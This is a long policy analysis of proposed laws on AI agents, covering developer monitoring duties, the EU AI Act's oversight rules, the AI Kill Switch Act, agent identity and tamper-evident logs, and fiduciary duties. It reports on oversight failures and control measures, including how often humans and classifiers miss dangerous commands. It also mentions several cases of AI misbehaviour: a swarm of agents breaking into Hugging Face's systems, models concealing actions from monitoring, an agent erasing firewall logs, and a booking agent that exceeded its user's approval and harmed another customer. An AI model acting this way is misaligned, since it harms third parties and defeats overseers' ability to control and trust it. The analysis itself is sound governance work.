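The September article comes closest to proposing a rule for agents. Lehane writes that as models gain autonomy, use more powerful tools and work for longer, the law should require developers to monitor them for misaligned behaviour and show that the safeguards work. OpenAI says it already monitors the full paths of its Astra model, including its written reasoning. A law could define this duty precisely, for example by stating what share of an agent's actions the developer must monitor, but OpenAI does not suggest a figure.

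OpenAI also wants developers to notify another organisation promptly when a model gets around that organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. The duty would apply "during development or evaluation", so it would cover an agent that broke out of a test and into someone's server, but not one that broke into a server while working for a paying customer, even though the victim would have just as much need to know.

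Anthropic's June framework has no duties specific to agents, but it covers them through two of its four risks, loss of control and automated research, and through its requirement to consider internal use. Developers would also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The framework's summary requires a new system card when a developer adds "a major new capability", but the detailed clause mentions only a more capable model or weaker safeguards. This leaves a gap for tools, since connecting an existing model to bank accounts might require a new card under the summary but not under the detailed clause.

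Neither company's plan sets rules for the permissions that customers give their agents, or duties for the shop that connects a refund tool. This limits what a test before release can achieve, because the evaluator has to choose some set of tools, and the dangerous combination may exist only in one customer's office. OpenAI's blueprint calls for assessments "tailored to the model's deployment context", but a developer often can't know that context in advance. Testing before release is a good way to find a model that would be dangerous almost anywhere, but a poor way to find an ordinary model that somebody has connected to the wrong account.

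### The power the government has already used

While the companies were publishing their plans, the White House was setting up a voluntary scheme. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that a June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Khan contrasts this scheme with the mandatory check in OpenAI's blueprint.

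The order soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its ideas for a lawful way to block models, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose details of the scheme.

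The withdrawal shows that the government can stop a model quickly without a published standard or independent evaluation, which both companies' plans would require. Mowshowitz calls the method "ad hoc" and says it permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He would prefer a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

This history also helps explain the October draft. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. Anthropic has a fair point that a power to halt a product needs limits, and that a rival's political connections or a quarrel with an official should not influence which models the public can use. The June framework addressed this by requiring the agency to treat equally capable models alike.

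But it is unclear whether the draft would prevent another withdrawal like the one in June. According to Stanciuc, it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Cimino says it would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If Cimino is right, the government could avoid the slow court process by using export controls again, and the limits Anthropic wants would not protect anyone. If the draft also bars the use of export controls to suspend a model, Congress would be replacing a fast power with a very slow one.

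### Other designs

The main rival to Anthropic's draft in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It grew out of a discussion draft they released in June. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the discussion draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. Like Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators and would displace state laws on frontier AI. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's draft because it sets standards or licensing requirements for the evaluators and makes a dangerous model easier to block.

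A court would normally apply the duty of care raised in the Senate only after harm had occurred. Claimants wouldn't have to prove an imminent catastrophe, so the customers who lost $50 could in principle sue, though few people sue over that amount. Because a ruling after the event can't prevent the first disaster, a duty of care would complement a power to block a release but couldn't replace it.

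By the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted rules that apply well before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses all five: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the company with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

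Embedded evaluators would suit agents particularly well, because a rule about releases doesn't cover agents that a company uses only internally. An evaluator inside the company could see what an agent has access to and whether anyone is monitoring it. But evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does, so who pays them and how long they stay would matter even more than with outside testers.

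In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks domestic rules are not enough. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in the United States alone would not provide enough time.

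### Whose interests the proposals serve

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accuses Anthropic of trying to write its own laws. The company had a lot at stake when it published its June framework. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

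In the companies' defense, Lehane writes that the rules should apply only to a few rich laboratories and not to start-ups or researchers. He adds that frontier labs largely set their own rules today, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture. Cimino explains that federal policymakers wanted to see what Anthropic's ideas would look like as legislation, and that the company shared the draft bill with only a few offices.

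Large firms sometimes support costly rules because small rivals can't afford them. Khan worries that audits and tests could become a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. OpenAI's blueprint contains no threshold, so nobody can rule this out. The concern applies less well to Anthropic's June framework, because a company that earns $500 million from AI or spends $1 billion on research can afford an evaluator.

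Firms can also support weak rules to prevent strong ones, and here the critics have a better case. Anthropic's October draft would displace state laws on testing, disclosure and incident reports, while giving Commerce no power to set or raise the federal standard. The developer could pay its own evaluator, and the court would have to consider the developer's losses. In June, Anthropic had suggested pooled funding, possible licences for evaluators and a block on companies that skipped their tests. The draft was weaker on each of these points than the framework it was supposed to represent. Cimino says the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law, and compromise is normal in legislation. But a company usually starts by asking for what it wants and lets its opponents argue for less.

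OpenAI's record is also mixed. It has endorsed bills that it had previously declined to support, which is some evidence of good faith because other people wrote them. But its blueprint would have the companies help design the tests they take, and would let them release their models regardless of the results.

Legislators still have reason to listen to the companies, which know more about their models than anyone else. But Khan sensibly concludes that legislators need the expertise to write policy themselves, instead of approving what companies send them. For a bill of this kind, legislators could start by asking who chooses the tester, who can change the standard and what happens if the test is never finished.

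### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. OpenAI's blueprint was still a policy paper, although Lehane had urged Congress to act before it adjourned.

Anthropic's draft was not yet a bill before Congress. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive after the leak, and Anthropic promised to revise the text. In October Cimino said the company was still working out whether and how to turn its newer ideas on pacing into legal language. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's latest proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The duty of care was also still only an idea. No federal statute currently requires a developer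 to have a model independently tested before releasing it.

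## Human oversight and the power to stop an agent

A test before release can't show what an agent will do with one company's accounts and customers, so lawmakers also rely on people who watch the agent at work. "Human oversight" can mean approval, where the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. It can mean supervision, where the agent carries on by itself while somebody watches and can intervene. Or it can mean review, where somebody checks what the agent has already done. The online shop's complaints agent could work under any of these:

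| Form of oversight | In the online shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An employee confirms every refund before the money moves | It takes up a person's time at every step |
| Supervision with the power to intervene | An employee watches a live list of refunds and can pause the agent | The employee may notice too late |
| Review afterwards | An accountant checks a sample of refunds every Friday | The money may be gone |

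Many users combine several forms of oversight. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, follow the work as it happens and review the results, but check less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that oversight begins when a developer configures the agent and plans the work. A statute that only requires "human oversight" therefore leaves a company a great deal of choice about when and how closely to check an agent.

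### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
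- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or press a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state

These abilities must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The list does not require a person to approve each action. The article comes closest to requiring this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for recruitment agents and other Annex III systems.

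A provider can build oversight measures into the system or describe measures for the deployer to carry out. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

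Suppose a vendor's instructions say that a recruiter should read every application the agent proposes to reject. The company appoints a trained recruiter with authority to overrule the agent, but gives her one hour to review 190 proposed rejections, or about 19 seconds each. Has the company broken the law?

Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring deployers to appoint competent overseers but not to put the provider's measures into practice. On that reading, a deployer that gives its recruiter 19 seconds per applicant probably hasn't broken the Act. This goes a little too far. Article 26 refers to deployers "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", and a regulator could argue that the recruiter lacks the necessary support. But the same sentence protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and the article sets no maximum caseload, no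 response time and no minimum share of work to check, so the regulator would have to rely on very general wording.

To explain an agent's limits, the provider has to know how the underlying model behaves, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough for this. A modest amendment would help on the deployer's side by requiring deployers to carry out the measures in the instructions, or document an equivalent, and to record how many decisions each overseer handles in an hour.

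### The arithmetic of approving everything

If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day and a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each, the reviewer needs

2,000 × 15 seconds = 30,000 seconds = 8 hours and 20 minutes.

If a reviewer spends 15 seconds on each action, reviewing one agent would take a full working day without breaks. The reviewer can read a refund request in that time but can't check the customer's file to see whether the complaint is true. At two minutes per action, the review would take almost 67 hours a day and need nine people. The agent also has to wait for every answer, so the company loses much of the speed it bought the agent for.

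Few companies will pay for this. The likelier results are that the reviewer starts approving without reading, or that somebody switches the prompts off.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

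A high approval rate isn't alarming in itself, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In a day of 2,000 approvals, all but the first 50 would come after that point.

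Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The human testers stopped six that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product. The testers were also working in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. Willison (2026), a software developer, finds it entirely believable that constant requests for confirmation wear people out. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the software, and wants more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

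Users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In many of those cases, users probably rejected the plan because they preferred another approach, not because they spotted a danger. Still, people seem to engage more with one meaningful decision than with dozens of small ones.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether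 they step in at the right moments.

The same research examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which are harder to check. Claude made these classifications, and it couldn't see any review that took place later in the customers' own systems.

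People who review an agent's work carefully can also be careless about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can delete data or read a password file without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review can miss these actions. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions unread more often than those who didn't, so training about the dangers may not help much. The respondents were volunteers who described their own habits, and they don't represent developers in general.

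Oversight remains difficult when users supervise an agent live instead of approving its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that watching in real time can catch mistakes early, but that users often can't keep up.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar view among experts from finance, technology companies and universities, who met on 9 February. Members said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and move them from back-office to market-facing work. One member thought that errors could become hard to detect, and that firms might have to monitor the individual parts of a system in real time instead of its outputs.

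In February the Bank of England (2026) also published a summary of earlier roundtables with banks and insurers, where several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. Both documents record the views of people outside the Bank, many of them from firms that would save money if the law required fewer human checks. But Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, took much the same position in June in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to be involved in everything that agents do.

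### Approval only for actions that are costly or hard to undo

An alternative is to ask a person only when a mistake would be expensive or permanent. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to the agent with 2,000 actions, 16 would need approval. The reviewer could spend five minutes on each, enough to open the file and check the complaint, and finish in 80 minutes.

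That share comes from traffic in which nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version. An agent that pays invoices would need many more approvals. But companies can make actions easier to undo. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours, an employee can cancel a wrong one the next morning.

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic and the experiment support it. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their responses.

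A rule of this kind leaves several things uncovered:

- **Small losses that add up.** With a threshold of €200, the agent can pay 400 wrong refunds of €50 and lose €20,000 without asking anyone, unless there is also a cap on the total.
- **Harmless steps that combine.** Reading a customer record looks reversible, but it no longer is once the agent has emailed the contents to a stranger.
- **Decisions that nobody reverses.** A company can reconsider a rejected applicant at any time. In practice it won't, unless somebody goes back and checks a sample of the rejections.

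It would be unwise for a law to let each user alone decide which actions need approval. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some wrote their own rules in advance about which consequences to allow, and these rules blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decisions to an AI reviewer. Legislators or providers could set a minimum list of actions that need approval, such as large payments, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients outside the company, and let deployers add to it.

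Even 16 careful approvals a day are useful only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. Deployers could measure this by borrowing Anthropic's method of occasionally inserting a bad request that can't take effect and recording how often the reviewer refuses it. A regulator could then use the refusal rate, rather than a job description, to judge whether people "effectively" oversee a system, as Article 14 requires.

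### What a stop control needs

When a bad action gets through, somebody has to stop the agent before it takes many more. Stopping it requires a trigger that people can state in advance, a party able to act in time, and a safe state to return to.

"Pause the agent if refunds exceed €5,000 in an hour" is a usable trigger, while "pause it if it behaves strangely" leaves the decision to whoever is watching. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents often work in new situations, where nobody can list the dangerous events beforehand. Basing triggers on the effects of an agent's actions, such as money paid, records deleted or messages sent, partly solves this problem. For example, the total an agent has paid out appears in the same account whatever caused it to overpay.

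It is hard for a person to stop an agent in time. If an agent acts every five seconds and its supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem, understand it and respond, the agent will take another 120 actions before the supervisor responds. Members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that agents could shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers (automatic halts, as on a stock exchange) would struggle to keep up. A limit in the payment software can block the next refund before it goes out. The stop also has to reach any jobs the agent has scheduled and any other agents it has given work to.

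Reaching a safe state is often the hardest part of stopping an agent, because halting it prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. Undoing those takes a rollback. An engineer can restore a database from last night's copy, but this also erases the correct entries made since then, and a sent email can't be rolled back at all. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that there may be no safe state to restore when an agent takes irreversible actions.

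Stopping an agent can also do harm. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the financial system. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a crash, and the same concern would apply to them.

This makes the last item in Article 14's list very demanding. A provider can decide what counts as a safe halt for the tools it supplies, but not for tools that a customer connects later.

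### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress would require the companies behind the most powerful models to build stop controls and would let the government order the companies to use them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hacking case. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes it as one of the few bipartisan proposals on the risks of advanced models. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9917, in committee.

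The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

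Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill also tells the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures for lesser risks:

1. slow the system down or limit access to it
2. disable one of its capabilities
3. suspend it
4. shut it down
5. move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version

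The government could issue an emergency order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than California's. The other types require no damage. They are interference with a lawful shutdown, a system concealing its actions from monitoring, and "loss of control", which includes any pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Read literally, the definition of loss of control would cover an office agent that started giving away snacks to please its customers. The order must be proportionate, so officials would not shut down a model over something so minor, but the definition gives them a lot of discretion.

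The company would have to comply before challenging the order, whereas Anthropic's draft bill on blocking dangerous models puts the challenge first. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It would also have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue test could owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days.

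In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares such controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers that can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Foreign customers may see these controls differently. Politico notes that other governments were already wary of Washington's apparent control over American models, and that the Secretary of State had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch".

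It is also unclear whether the bill covers the case that gave it momentum. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies because its models escaped from a closed research environment. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that another company's servers do not qualify as one. Adding a sentence that counts any effect outside the test environment as an incident would settle the question.

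### A hosted model, a downloaded copy and a half-finished payment

The bill works best for a hosted model. Suppose a criminal tricks the AI agents that handle complaints for thousands of shops into sending him money, and all of them run on one developer's servers. The developer can suspend the pattern of use that the criminal relies on and leave everyone else's service running. But the government would rarely be fast enough to order this. The Secretary must first consult two other officials and determine that an incident has occurred, and the company has 15 days to report one. A theft that takes one night would be over before the order came. The duty to have the controls ready is therefore more useful than the power to order their use, which matters mainly when a company refuses to act.

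Suppose the developer has published the model's parameters, and a small firm runs a copy on its own machines. The firm doesn't earn $500 million from the model, so the bill doesn't cover it. The developer may be covered, but it can't stop the firm's computers. The bill doesn't specify whether the duty to be able to shut down "such technology" extends to copies. If it does, no covered company could lawfully publish a model of this size. If it doesn't, the bill requires no kill switch for the copies. The Secretary must, however, consider how companies release their models when updating the definitions.

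Other companies may be better placed to act against a copy. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) proposes payment systems as a practical and reversible chokepoint. If a bank closes an agent's account, the model keeps running, but the agent can no longer spend money from that account. This does not stop an agent from causing harm that requires no payment.

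Finally, take an agent that is paying a supplier €40,000 from a company's bank account. It has to check the invoice, send the payment order to the bank and then mark the invoice as paid. An emergency order stops the model after the second step. The bank has already accepted the payment, so the money goes out, but the company's books still show the invoice as unpaid. The next morning an employee, or the restarted agent, pays it again.

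Stopping the model worked as the bill intends, but the company may still lose €40,000. The bill would require the developer to notify users as far as practicable, and the Secretary could require a move to a backup system, but the bill has no rule about unfinished transactions. A well-known engineering remedy is to give each payment a unique reference and have the bank reject a second order with the same one. The company can also have its software record each payment before sending it, so that whoever takes over knows what to check with the bank. Only the deployer, the toolmaker and the bank can put these measures in place, and the bill does not require any of them to do so.

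## Identifying agents, limiting their permissions and recording their actions

A bank that wants to stop an agent from paying the same invoice twice has to know which agent it is dealing with and whom to call, and this isn't always obvious. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI did not report that the agents were its own until 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

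*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) looks at shared systems outside the agents, including ones that tie an agent's actions to a person or company. Members of the US Congress have since put similar ideas into bills, and several governments have put them into guidance.

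### One purchase and the records it leaves

Suppose Ana asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes in size 39 from a large online marketplace, for no more than $120. The company that provides the agent has given it an identifier, a unique number that carries the company's digital signature. (Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it.) Ana signs a delegation record, which names her, the agent, the marketplace, the spending limit and an expiry time of midnight. The purchase could then go like this:

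1. The agent shows the marketplace its identifier and the delegation record.
2. The marketplace checks both signatures and the expiry time, and checks that Ana hasn't withdrawn her permission.
3. The agent picks a pair for $115, and the marketplace compares the price with the limit.
4. Ana's bank pays against a code that works once, for up to $120.
5. The agent's provider and the marketplace each log the order.

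| Record | What it proves | Who can rely on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which company vouches for the agent | The marketplace, a regulator | Whether the agent works properly |
| Delegation record | That someone with Ana's key approved a purchase of up to $120 | The marketplace, the bank, a court | Whether that person was Ana |
| Payment code | That the bank had permission to pay | Ana, the bank | Whether Ana wanted these shoes |
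| Log | What the agent did, as its provider recorded it | Ana, an investigator | Whether the entries are true and complete |

If the shoes arrive in size 41, the log should show that Ana asked for 39 and the agent ordered 41. The marketplace and the bank can show that they followed the agent's instructions and stayed within Ana's limit. Liability law determines who pays for the mistake, but without these records Ana and the provider would have to argue from memory.

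### Permissions that expire and logs that reveal changes

An expiry time limits what a thief can do with a stolen permission. If Ana had given the agent a standing permission to spend up to $120 per purchase, a thief who used it ten times a day for three days before anyone noticed could take

10 × 3 × $120 = $3,600.

A permission for a single purchase is worth at most $120 to the thief, and nothing after midnight.

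*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, includes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. No alert goes off because the agent was allowed to do both. The log looks legitimate because every action in it carries the trusted agent's name.

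Checking an agent's permissions at every action, instead of once at the start, would let the company withdraw them in the middle of a job, but it would not stop the attacker if the permissions were too broad. A purchasing agent that can propose changes to a contract but can't make them is safer, regardless of how often the company checks its permissions.

In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write anywhere in the file system. An agent should therefore never be able to edit the record of its own actions.

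People can edit logs too, so engineers link the entries in a way that reveals changes. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, which comes out completely different if even one character of the text changes. If *rᵢ* is the entry for step *i*, the log stores the fingerprint

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so rewriting step 3 changes *h₃* and every later fingerprint. Anyone who has kept a copy of the last fingerprint will see that it no longer matches.

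That copy has to be kept where the log keeper can't change it, since a provider that holds the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it. In Ana's case, the provider could include the latest fingerprint in her order confirmation. Even then, the chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. A reliable record also doesn't necessarily change behaviour, since punished agents in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town soon offended again.

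### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. They argue that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running in their systems, because employees switch agents on, vendors deploy them and other software contains them. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards on how an organisation can:

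- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying on the vendor's word
- monitor agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that NIST would have a year from enactment to write the standards, which would cover tamper-proof logs.

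For the online shop, the inventory might list the complaints agent, its vendor, the employee in charge of it and its permission to issue refunds. Ideally it would also list a scheduling assistant that someone in marketing installed and forgot about. But an agent that uses an employee's log-in can look just like the employee, and the inventory will omit any agent that the search software misses. That is a reason to have NIST work on ways to find agents, and a reason not to treat a list that looks complete as proof that every agent has been found.

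The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and only federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Supporters argue that government purchasing can spread a standard without a general mandate. A vendor that adds verifiable identities for a federal customer has little reason to remove them for other customers. GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names, praises the bill for using federal adoption to put open standards into practice while keeping the market open to businesses of every size.

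Some of the design's supporters would also gain customers from it. Palo Alto Networks sells network security. Infoblox, which welcomes standards built on the domain name system (the internet's address book), sells services for that system. The design may still be a good one, since shops and banks already use the domain name system and an open standard would let other companies compete. But NIST should compare it with designs from companies that have nothing to sell in this area.

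The one-year deadline may be too late for shopping agents. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese payment service Alipay have each published a protocol for purchases by agents, and a small shop may have to support all of them. NIST already has an initiative on agent standards, and the National Law Review quotes its worry that without them innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The bill may also move slowly. Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and that in the same week US officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach.

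### The AI AGENT Act and a duty to the user

Senator Mark Warner's bill deals with agents that act for consumers. He released a draft on 29 June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). The details below come from the June draft.

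The draft is as much about competition as about safety. It would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers the right to appoint an agent to shop, post and manage settings for them. The platform would have to give the agent access through a special interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* compares the interface to a service door.

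Before an agent could use this means of access, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or a recognised certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the provider to wait for the result, so an agent could apparently shop for almost six months before anyone had checked the registration. A provisional status with low spending limits would be an easy fix.

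A certificate from a recognised body would create a presumption that the provider complies with its duties. The draft excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform, to keep these bodies independent. A body with three equally large clients, all agent providers, would pass that test.

The most unusual part of the draft is a set of duties like those of a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, as a trustee does. An agent would have to:

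- safeguard the user's data, and use it only to provide the service
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense
- avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission

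No contract or consent form could waive these duties. Warner had already argued in a June statement (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) that agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, above all in financial services. The case for such a duty is strong because Ana can't see why her agent chose one shop over another, and a provider that earns money from shops has a reason to steer her.

But the wording doesn't quite cover that provider. The draft forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent" to the user's detriment, and software can't itself profit. A court would probably treat the company's benefit as the agent's, but the bill should name the provider. The rule also leaves unclear whether the provider may take commissions. If a shop pays the provider $5 for a sale and Ana gets the shoes at the best price available, it is hard to show that she lost anything.

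The duties can also conflict. Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a sofa on credit at 30% interest. Following her instructions would cause her a foreseeable loss, and she can't waive the duty to avoid such losses. A cautious provider would have the agent refuse, which gives the software more control over her money than most adults would accept. Legislators could solve this by letting the user confirm a risky purchase after a plain warning.

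Rutgers law professor Ellen P. Goodman makes a more basic objection in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*. The duties work only if an agent can understand what a particular consumer wants and the consumer can understand what the agent did. Goodman writes that neither condition is met yet. A price limit and a shoe size are easy to specify in a delegation record, but "something comfortable that will last" is not, and a provider could defend almost any choice as meeting that request.

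All these duties are owed to the user. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. Under the draft, the user might have a complaint, because the agent may have gone beyond what she reasonably expected, but the customer who lost her place would have no complaint, although the agent harmed her most. A gym would also be too small to count as a large platform. So a duty of loyalty needs to be paired with a duty not to harm other people while serving the user.

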